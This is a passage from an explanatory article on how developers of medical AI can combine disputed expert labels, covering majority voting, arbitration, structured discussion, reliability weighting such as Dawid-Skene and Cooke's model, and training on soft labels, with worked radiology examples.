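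| Unclear instructions | Experts describe the item in the same way but label it differently | Define the answers, and split any question that asks two things at once |
| Open case | Well-informed experts are unsure, and no available fact would settle the matter | Record the uncertainty, and revise the label if better evidence arrives |
| Framework disagreement | Experts repeat their own answers and defend them, and those with the same stated standard agree | Choose a standard openly, or keep a separate label for each one |

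## Settling a disagreement by vote or discussion

Clearer instructions and a second look at the film will end some disputes but not all, and most datasets allow only one answer. Developers have no standard way of choosing it. A 2025 review of AI devices that read eye images, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, covers 167 test datasets. One grader labelled each image in 29 of them, two graders in 43, and three or more in 41. The number of graders was not reported for the rest. When graders disagreed, some teams took the majority's answer, some had the graders talk until they agreed, and some asked a senior clinician to decide.

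### Majority vote

In a majority vote, an odd number of experts label the film independently and the developer records the more common answer. This needs no meeting, and anybody can check the count. The main argument for it comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more accurate than its members. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent.

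A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are:

P(majority of three is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each radiologist is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three members of a panel are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

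By the same arithmetic, if each radiologist is right only 40% of the time on hard films, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Each extra pair of radiologists makes the label on these films less likely to be right.

The figure of 94.2% is also an average over all films, including those on which everybody agrees. When five independent radiologists, each right 80% of the time, split three to two, the two minority votes cancel two of the majority votes, leaving one. The majority is therefore right on 80% of such films, the same as a single radiologist. If only one patient in five has pneumonia, and the radiologists are equally accurate with sick and healthy patients, a three-to-two vote for pneumonia is right only half the time.

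### Shared training and shared evidence

Putting the radiologists in separate rooms does not make their errors independent. People who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

Suppose that 20% of films contain a kind of shadow that the radiologists' training covered badly. Each radiologist is right on 40% of these films and 90% of the others, so each still averages 80%. But when one radiologist is wrong, a colleague is wrong 40% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. A majority of three is right on 84.8% of films and a majority of five on 85.7%. Beyond five, accuracy falls because a larger panel is more likely to get the hard films wrong. When five radiologists split three to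 two, the majority is right only 58% of the time, since nearly two-thirds of those films contain the shadow.

Better training would not remove the problem entirely, because the film itself may be misleading. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If the hair has misled ten jurors, it will probably mislead the eleventh. The majority of a larger jury is more likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but here the ideal observer would be wrong too. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

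For example, suppose 90% of films point to the right answer, and each radiologist's reading matches an ideal observer's 87.5% of the time. Each radiologist is then right 80% of the time, as before, but no panel can be right more than 90% of the time.

| Radiologists voting | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Film misleading 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
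| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| Approached by a very large panel | 100% | 80% | 90% |

When experts share a source, counting their votes can still add evidence, but only about how to read that source. A sixth radiologist may help establish what an X-ray shows. If the X-ray is misleading, the developer needs other evidence, such as a CT scan or the patient's temperature.

### A senior expert who breaks ties

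Many projects save money by having two people label everything and a more senior person decide the disputes. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study of diabetic eye disease in Liberia, two optometrists graded the photographs without seeing each other's grades or the AI's. A senior retina specialist then decided the cases where they disagreed.

For a yes-or-no question, having a third person read only the films on which the first two disagree amounts to a majority vote of three, because her vote could not change the result on the others. If the first two are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of films. With an arbiter who is also right 80% of the time, 89.6% of the final labels are correct. A full vote of three would be equally accurate but take 3 readings per film instead of 2.32. At two minutes a film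 and $200 an hour, arbitration costs about $15.50 a film and the full vote $20. An arbiter who is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to 92.8%.

The arbiter never sees the films that both readers got wrong. In the last example these are 4% of all films, which is more than half of the remaining errors. A developer can look for them by also sending the arbiter some films on which the first two readers agreed. Fancourt, Deloria Knoll and colleagues did this in *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* (2017). Their study used 4,172 X-rays of children in hospital with severe pneumonia in seven countries. Two trained readers chose one of five answers for each film, such as "normal" or "consolidation" (a dense patch in the lung), and agreed on only 43.5%. Two arbitrators then read each disputed film without seeing the earlier answers, and discussed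 it if they disagreed.

The arbitrators also used this process on 184 films on which the first readers had agreed, and reached the same answer as those readers for 129 (70%). Nobody knows which pair was right about the other 55, but agreement between two readers was clearly not enough to make a label reliable. Unanimity among three can be unreliable too. In *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia*, three observers independently gave the same score to 93 cats' hips, but disagreed about 27 of them at a second reading.

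One person's habits can also become the ground truth. If the arbiter reports pneumonia more readily than her colleagues, the labels on disputed films will reflect her lower threshold. The final grades may also agree much more with one of the original graders than with another. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, the grades after arbitration agreed with the second grader at a kappa of 0.84 and with the first at 0.66. The second grader may have been more accurate, but we can't tell from the kappas. Since seniority is a weak guide to accuracy, an arbiter should take the same screening test as everyone else.

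### Discussion until everybody agrees

The experts can instead label the items independently and then talk through the disputed ones until they all give the same answer. This assumes that they change their minds because they hear good reasons, rather than because a colleague sounds confident or they want to finish.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three weaknesses of voting that discussion can reduce. Voting overcounts widely known evidence, gives people equal weight regardless of how much evidence they have, and misses conclusions that require combining what several people know. Suppose two radiologists see a hazy patch and diagnose pneumonia, while a third has seen the same patch on last year's film. Pneumonia would win a vote two to one, but in a discussion the third radiologist can tell the others that the patch is probably an old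 scar.

But discussion doesn't always help. With a mathematical model and simulations, Dietrich and Spiekermann found four conditions in which it can make the majority less accurate:

- People start with entirely separate evidence.
- They are bad at explaining their evidence but good at taking in other people's.
- Some evidence is much easier to explain than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to take in than the rest.

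Discussion can spread a few pieces of evidence through the group, which then affect too many votes. Evidence that is easy to explain can have an advantage. A radiologist, for instance, can easily point to a white patch but may struggle to explain why the lungs as a whole look healthy to her. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussions in which everyone contributes and no kind of evidence is favored.

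Some people may also influence a discussion more than others. After the four arbitrators in the childhood pneumonia study discussed 1,214 films in pairs, 34% of the final answers matched one arbitrator's first opinion and only 15% matched another's. Fancourt and colleagues had expected 25% for each. The arbitrator whose first opinion prevailed most often may have been the best reader or just the most persuasive.

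### Diabetic eye disease: votes against discussion

The best-known comparison of votes with discussion is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs and then discussed every photograph they disagreed on.

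After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, they had caught between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote on their first answers had included 185 of them, or 88%, so the discussion added 25. It also removed 10 that the majority had included. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, caught 84% by majority vote.

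These percentages measure agreement with the specialists' own later opinion, so they do not show that discussion brought the labels closer to the truth.

The reasons for the differences are better evidence. A retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the consensus differed from the ophthalmologists' majority, and attributed 69 of the differences to a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) and 39 to confusing damage with a flaw in the image, such as dust on the lens. Pointing out a bulge that a colleague missed, or noticing the same speck on several patients' photographs, probably makes the labels more accurate. But the specialists also found that the official definitions left unclear boundaries between grades, and agreed on more precise definitions. This makes the grades more reproducible but adds no new information about the patients' eyes.

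Krause and colleagues limited the amount of discussion by using discussed labels for only 3,737 photographs, about 0.22% of those used to develop their model. They used the discussed labels to choose the model's settings and trained it on ordinary labels. Its AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. However, they had also changed the image resolution, the model's design and the amount of training data, so the improvement does not show how much the discussed labels helped.

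Other panels can reproduce this kind of consensus. In Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, five panels of three specialists each settled the grades of the same 499 photographs, one panel in person and four online. Weighted kappas for agreement between the online panels and the in-person panel were between 0.92 and 0.96. This is strong evidence of reproducibility, but specialists with similar training could also reproduce one another's mistakes. Panels that recorded specific features of each photograph needed fewer rounds to agree.

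Discussion also leaves a record of the experts' reasons. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes an online panel of specialists who disagreed on 170 of 499 eye images and could review each one up to 15 times. The researchers later showed some of the discussions to less specialised eye professionals, who understood the specialists' answers better than colleagues who were told only which of their own answers were wrong. On new images, those who had read the discussions were significantly more accurate for one of four diseases, although accuracy was again measured against the specialists' consensus.

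### When an equal disagrees

When two equally good radiologists disagree during a discussion, each has to decide how far to change their mind. Philosophers who hold the conciliatory view think each should move towards the other, because neither has a reason to prefer their own answer. If one puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% and the other at 20%, then on this view both should move to about 50%.

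Defenders of the steadfast view reply that she can keep her opinion if she has read the film correctly. The film supports her answer as well as it did before, and moving halfway would mean giving up a correct reading because of someone else's mistake. But a radiologist who has misread the film may feel just as sure.

When two doctors read an X-ray differently, much depends on whether one has a reason the other hasn't considered. If one has found a thin fracture line that the other hasn't noticed, she should point it out before either changes their reading. If both have examined the same faint shadow and heard each other's reasons, the conciliatory view, that each should move toward the other's opinion, is more persuasive.

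Whichever view is right, the radiologists should record their first answers before the discussion, or the developer may mistake a split for unanimity.

### Anonymous rounds

In a meeting, a junior radiologist may defer to a senior one because of rank. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Panel members answer separately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The members then answer again, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until they reach a level of agreement that the coordinator chose in advance.

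The RAND/UCLA method, from the 1980s, is for questions about what doctors should do. A panel, often of nine, reads a review of the evidence and privately rates a treatment from 1 to 9 for each type of patient. The members then meet, see how the ratings were spread, discuss them and privately rate again, but they don't have to agree. A median of 7 to 9 means the treatment is appropriate, and a median of 1 to 3 means it is not. If the median falls in between, or several members are at each end of the scale, the result is "uncertain".

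Anonymity reduces the influence of rank but not the pressure to conform. A radiologist who sees four votes for pneumonia may switch without looking at the film again, and her new vote then adds no evidence. Asking for a written reason with each change makes this easier to spot. The extra rounds also cost money. If three independent radiologists are each right 80% of the time, they will disagree on 48% of films, and two further rounds on those films would nearly double the average number of readings per film, from 3 to 5.9.

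Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested anonymous rounds of discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays. They divided nine radiologists into two groups and drew a panel of three from each group for every film. The radiologists first looked for six findings independently, then reviewed the disputed films online for up to two rounds, seeing their colleagues' labels and comments but not their names. The researchers compared three ways of combining each panel's answers: a majority vote, an "any positive" rule that counts a finding as present if at least one of the three reports it, and the result after discussion. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups.

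| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority vote | Any positive | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (hazy or dense patches in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

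Majority voting beat single radiologists on every finding, but discussion clearly improved on the majority for only two, fractures and fluid. Radiologists often overlook a small fracture and accept it once someone points it out, so disputes about fractures almost always ended with "present". This is also why the any-positive rule works well for fractures, though it works badly for findings that radiologists often report when they aren't there. If each of three independent radiologists wrongly reports pneumonia in 10% of healthy patients, the any-positive rule wrongly labels 27% of healthy patients as having it, compared with about 3% for a majority vote.

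The experiment measured only reproducibility, because the researchers had no CT scans to check the answers against. In one case, the two panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so at least one was wrong. Even after discussion, one panel reported more cases than the other for five of the six findings. Discussion had brought members of the same panel closer to agreement, but the two panels still applied different standards.

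### Three votes against two

For the film with three votes for pneumonia and two against, majority rule gives "pneumonia" immediately. In the examples above, a majority of this size was right 80% of the time if the radiologists' errors were independent and 58% if they shared a blind spot. These figures don't account for how common pneumonia is. A senior radiologist could decide instead, but unless she is clearly more accurate on this kind of film, her judgement is only a sixth vote. If she says "no", the vote is tied at three to three.

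The developer should first try an anonymous round, in case the two who said "no" overlooked a patch. Or one of them may have noticed that the patch is only overlying breast tissue, and may persuade the other three to change their answer. Either way, the new label would rest on something all five can check on the film.

If all five radiologists have seen the patch and still disagree over whether it is pneumonia or fluid, more discussion is unlikely to help. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, the two groups agreed no better about opacities after discussion than after a simple vote. Another five radiologists might settle this film the other way. The developer should stop after two rounds and look for the patient's history or a later scan. If she finds neither and the dataset has only one column for the diagnosis, she can enter "pneumonia", but she should keep the five votes in a separate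 file.

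## Weighting experts by their reliability

A vote of three to two counts every radiologist equally. If the two who said "no" are much more accurate than the three who said "yes", their votes should count for more. The developer has to work out how much more, and how to tell who is reliable when nobody knows the right answers.

### How one expert can outweigh two

Suppose three experts answer a question for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. Experts A and B are each right 60% of the time and C is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. A and B say yes, and C says no.

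A has a 60% chance of saying yes if the answer is yes and a 40% chance if the answer is no, so her yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. B's vote does the same. C's no vote multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.

odds of yes = 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.0526 = 2.25 × 0.0526 = 0.118

The probability of yes is therefore 0.118 / 1.118, or about 11%, so the best label is "no", even though the majority said "yes". Eight independent experts like A would have to agree to outweigh C. Over many films, a majority vote of A, B and C would be right only 81.6% of the time, so the developer would do better to use C's labels alone.

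A single accuracy figure is often too crude for weighting an expert's votes. Suppose a radiologist reports pneumonia in 95% of patients who have it and 40% of those who don't. Her "yes" multiplies the odds of pneumonia by only 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40), but her "no" divides them by 12 (0.60 / 0.05). To weight her votes correctly, the developer needs both her false-positive and false-negative rates.

### The Dawid-Skene model

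Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate experts' error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied their method to ratings from five anaesthetists, who had read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

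The model assumes that each case has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each expert has a table of error rates. One row of the table might show how often she answers 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the true class is 2. The likelihood is the probability of getting all the answers that the experts actually gave:

L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of cases in class k, yᵢⱼ is expert j's answer on case i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the chance that she gives that answer when the true class is k. The formula multiplies the experts' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true class is fixed.

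The aim is to find the shares and error tables that make L as large as possible. If the developer knew the true classes, she could count each expert's errors. If she knew the error tables, she could work out the probable class of each case, as in the example with A, B and C. She knows neither, so the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. For a yes-or-no question, the steps are:

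1. Estimate the answers. For each case, calculate the probability of yes, Pᵢ = ρAᵢ / (ρAᵢ + (1 − ρ)Bᵢ). Here ρ is the current estimate of the share of cases that are yes, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the probabilities of the experts' votes if the answer is yes or no.
2. Estimate the error rates. Set ρ to the average of the Pᵢ. An expert's sensitivity is the sum of Pᵢ over the cases where she said yes, divided by the sum over all cases. Her false-positive rate is the same calculation with 1 − Pᵢ in place of Pᵢ.

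A common starting guess for Pᵢ is the share of experts who said yes. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, so it is worth trying several starting guesses.

This may look circular, but agreement between independent experts does contain information about their accuracy. Over many films, A and B would agree 52% of the time, and each would agree with C 59% of the time. If half of the right answers are yes, and each expert is equally accurate on both kinds of film, then for any two experts with accuracies p and q:

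2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.04 for A and B, and 0.18 for either of them with C. So (2p_C − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, and C's accuracy is 95%. C comes out as the most accurate of the three because A and B each agree with C more often than with each other.

The same equation has a second solution, in which C is right 5% of the time and A and B 40%. The votes fit both solutions equally well, so the developer has to assume that the experts are generally better than chance. She also needs at least three experts, because the rate at which two agree doesn't show which is better.

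In *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted a modern version of the model to the anaesthetists' ratings. They estimated that 37% of the patients belonged in class 1, and that the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times put class 1 patients in the correct class 86% of the time. For most patients, the model's estimated class was almost certain. One exception was the third patient, who had a 61% chance of being in class 2 and a 39% chance of being in class 1. Some of this certainty may be unjustified, because the model treats one anaesthetist's three ratings as independent evidence, even though the anaesthetist may have misunderstood a form in the same way each time.

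When the assumptions hold, weighting raters can be much more accurate than an unweighted vote. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three raters per item who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. But two of the twelve simulated raters were adversarial. The gain was only 3.0 to 3.5 points in a version that had no adversarial raters and in which raters were equally accurate on positives and negatives.

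Recent methods build the same idea into language model training. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates each labeller's expertise while the model is learning from the labels.

### When the larger school is wrong

Dawid-Skene estimates each expert's reliability from their agreement with the others, so it can go badly wrong when experts share a mistake. Suppose five radiologists label the same 100 films. All five correctly label the 40 that show obvious pneumonia and the 40 that are clearly normal. The other 20 show an old scar. Three of the radiologists trained at a hospital that taught them to call such scars pneumonia, and the other two learned to recognise them as scars.

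If the algorithm starts from the vote shares, it gives each scar film a 60% chance of being pneumonia. The two radiologists who are always right then appear to miss 23% of pneumonias, while the other three appear to raise false alarms in 17% of healthy patients. Using these error rates, the algorithm raises the probability of pneumonia on the scar films to 93%, and in the next round to over 99.9%.

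| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists who call scars pneumonia | 80% | 100% |
| Two radiologists who recognise scars | 100% | 80% |

Different starting guesses would not solve this problem, because the wrong solution fits the votes better than the right one. If errors are independent, two people are more likely to make the same 20 mistakes than three people are.

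Adding a few known answers may not be enough either. Suppose CT scans show that five of the 20 disputed films show scars, not pneumonia, and the developer fixes those labels at "no" before running the algorithm again. The algorithm still gives the other 15 films a 98% chance of showing pneumonia, because it treats three matching votes as three separate pieces of evidence. A person who saw the same three radiologists misread all five films would probably stop trusting them on the other 15.

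Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, found a similar failure in real data. They applied the model to three tests for hearing impairment in 666 people whose true condition was known from a better test. The three tests tended to misclassify the same people.

| | Estimated from the three tests alone | Measured against the true condition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
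| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 62%, 75% |
| False-positive rates of the three tests | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| Chance of impairment if all three tests are positive | 99% | 63% |
| Chance of impairment if all three tests are negative | 1% | 23% |

With three yes-or-no tests, the results cannot show whether the tests' errors are independent. The eight possible patterns of results give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of people with the condition and two error rates for each test. The model can therefore fit the data exactly even when the errors are not independent. In the published version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes write that the estimates "clearly have no basis" if independence fails.

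With more experts, a model can also estimate which of them tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tried this with six language models as judges. Compared with weighted voting that assumed independence, allowing for shared errors raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on faulty summaries. This is good evidence that the correction can help, but a developer without known answers can't tell whether she has chosen the right one. Pepe and Janes cite research in which different assumptions about how errors were related gave very different estimates of accuracy from the same data.

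Pullin and colleagues also analysed five dentists' readings of dental X-rays, which show how hard this can be to judge. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. According to the model, this dentist was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones, which implies many false alarms. That is plausible, but the votes would be the same if the fifth dentist had noticed early decay that the other four had learned to ignore.

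The model assumes a single true class, which causes a different problem when several answers are defensible. Tian and Zhu (2012) point out in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* that people can then get low reliability scores just for holding a reasonable minority view. Their alternative gives people credit for belonging to a sizeable group on many tasks, even if it isn't the largest. They acknowledge that this can fail when a task misleads most people towards the same wrong answer.

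Dawid-Skene can also erase a real dispute from the data. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety. The resulting labels were more than 99% certain for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. That certainty is misleading if the raters had different standards of safety.

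### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, judged experts by how well they answered questions with known answers, instead of by their agreement with one another. He set out this "classical model" in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model is for estimating uncertain quantities, such as how often a valve in a nuclear plant will fail. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the quantities are seed questions, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn.

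The calibration score measures whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as she expects. If she is well calibrated, 5% fall below her low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. With N seed questions, the analyst compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ:

D = 2N × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

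The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large. Suppose that on ten seed questions, one expert's ranges contain every true value, with five above her medians and five below. Her D is 2.1, and her calibration score is about 0.55. Another expert gives narrower ranges and misses six true values, three above his ranges and three below, with the other four split evenly around his medians. His D is 15.0, and his score is about 0.002.

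An expert could easily be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If the informativeness scores are 1.0 for the first expert and 1.7 for the second, the first still gets more than 99% of the weight. Calibration usually dominates because it can vary by a factor of hundreds or more, while informativeness varies much less.

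Critics have asked whether these weights help on questions that the analyst did not use to set them. Robert Clemen, in his 2008 *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that the weights had no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's calibration score and so gives that expert more weight on the omitted question.

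Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017) used a different test on 33 later studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. They scored higher because their forecasts were about twice as informative, even though they were less well calibrated. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an overconfident forecast would do.

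For yes-or-no labels, a developer can apply the same principle by weighting radiologists according to their results on films that also have CT scans. These films have to resemble the disputed ones. In the scar example, all five radiologists would get a perfect score on a test with only obvious films, but a test with enough scar films would show that the smaller group was right.

### The surprisingly popular answer

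Experts can't be scored on test questions if no similar cases have known answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, instead ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people in their study said yes, because they knew Philadelphia was a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, probably because they knew about Harrisburg and realised that others didn't. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, so the rule selected it.

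To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" if the true answer were "no", and 90% would if it were "yes". Everyone knows these two figures but not which answer is true, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say "yes". If the true answer is "no", about 60% say "yes", which is less than predicted, and the rule chooses "no". If the true answer is "yes", about 90% say "yes", which is more than predicted, and the rule chooses "yes". A majority vote would choose "yes" in both cases.

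Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to estimate the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works were rare, and a vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The same could happen with a rare disease, if every radiologist leans towards "no" because so few patients have it.

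The medical evidence is thin. Twenty-five dermatologists each looked at 60 of 80 photographs of skin lesions and judged whether the lesions were malignant, and the researchers compared their answers with biopsy results. The rule agreed with the biopsies more than majority vote did, as measured by kappa. But in the researchers' own simulations, even a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents would show a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time.

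A more basic problem is also that the rule cannot distinguish a better-informed minority from a mistaken one. In the case of the disputed X-ray, suppose the three radiologists who say "pneumonia" each predict that 90% of their colleagues will agree, while the two who say "no" each predict that 70% will say "pneumonia". The average prediction is 82% and the actual share is 60%, so the rule chooses "no". That is correct if the two know about a kind of scar that the other three have never heard of. But the votes and predictions would be the same if the two followed a discredited theory, knowing that most radiologists reject it, while the other three didn't realise that anyone still believed it. The rule would then choose the wrong answer.

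The mathematical guarantee excludes the second case by assuming that everyone knows how people would vote if each answer were true. Prelec and colleagues recognise that real people don't fully meet this assumption, and that the rule can't overcome misleading evidence. Other researchers have adapted the idea to panels of language models. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that this version needs accurate estimates of how one model's answers predict another's, which can take a lot of data, and that it still assumes independent errors.

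### Weighting three votes against two

If the three radiologists who said "pneumonia" are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their votes multiply the odds of pneumonia by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. To cancel this, each of the two who said "no" would have to divide the odds by 8, which requires an accuracy of 89%. This assumes a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone reads the film. If only one patient in five has it, the odds start at 1 to 4, and pneumonia is less likely than not if the two who said "no" are even slightly more accurate than 80%.

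A screening test with 100 films can't reliably distinguish an accuracy of 80% from one of 85%. The developer can estimate the prevalence of pneumonia much more precisely from the clinic's records, and should include that figure before weighting the radiologists. She should use the radiologists' scores to overrule the majority only if those scores differ greatly and the test included films like this one.

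## Training a model on labels that experts dispute

If the developer can't tell which of the five radiologists to trust, she may not have to decide before training. She has kept their votes in a separate file, so she can train a model on the votes instead of on one final answer.

### Three ways to use five votes

During training, a model gives each film a probability for each possible answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label. The usual formula is cross-entropy:

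L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the label that goes to answer k, and qₖ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all the films.

If the developer uses the majority label, "pneumonia" gets a share of 1 and the loss is −ln q, where q is the model's probability of pneumonia. This loss keeps falling as q approaches 100%. The disputed film therefore has the same target as a film on which all five radiologists agreed on pneumonia.

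With a soft label of 60% yes and 40% no, the loss is:

L = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.6. The loss is 0.67 at that point and 1.85 at q = 0.99, so the model minimizes the loss by reproducing the radiologists' split. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training has the same target, on average, if the program draws one of the votes at random each time it reaches the film and uses that vote as an ordinary label.

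These results are for a single film. On a new film, a model's output is closer to the average label of similar training films. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would report pneumonia on a certain type of film, and a new panel of five reads each one. The majority will report pneumonia on 68% of these films, so a model trained on majority labels will learn to output 68%, while one trained on soft labels will learn to output 60%.

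Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on 10,000 small photographs of everyday objects, each labelled by many people. Models trained on majority labels and on soft labels were about equally accurate, at 85.7% and 86.9%. But the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with soft labels. With only five votes per photograph, cycling through the votes one at a time worked slightly better than a soft label, with a loss of 0.565 instead of 0.586. The difference is small and comes from five training runs, but it has a plausible explanation. Five votes give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. If 60% of radiologists would say yes, a panel of five will split three to two in favour only 35% of the time. Training on single votes adds randomness, which may stop the model from fitting each rough estimate too closely.

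The third option is to give the model a separate output for each radiologist. The outputs usually share most of the model, because training a whole model for each person can take too long, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out. Separate outputs can distinguish two situations that look the same in a soft label. On one film, all five outputs might be 60%, meaning any of the radiologists might give either label. On another, three might be close to 100% and two close to 0%, meaning the radiologists have firm and opposite opinions.

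The drawback is that each output learns from only one person's labels. When Lin and colleagues trained their model separately on scores from each of the nine business-proposal experts, it matched an expert's exact score on only 22% to 46% of new proposals.

### Why a 60/40 split is not a 60% chance of pneumonia

A model trained on soft labels predicts how radiologists will vote, which can be very different from the chance that the patient is ill. Suppose again that one patient in five has pneumonia, and that each radiologist is right 80% of the time, with sick and healthy patients alike, and makes errors independently of the others. The odds of pneumonia then start at 1 to 4, and each vote for pneumonia multiplies them by 4, while each vote against divides them by 4.

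| Votes for pneumonia | Soft label | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 6% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.02% |

A doctor who reads the model's 40% as the chance of disease would overestimate it more than sixfold.

The developer can't rely on this table to correct the outputs, because real radiologists may share a blind spot or apply different standards. To convert votes into probabilities of disease, she needs CT scans for some of the patients, so that she can count how often those with each split of votes have pneumonia. Without the scans, she should describe the output as the share of radiologists who would report pneumonia.

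### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

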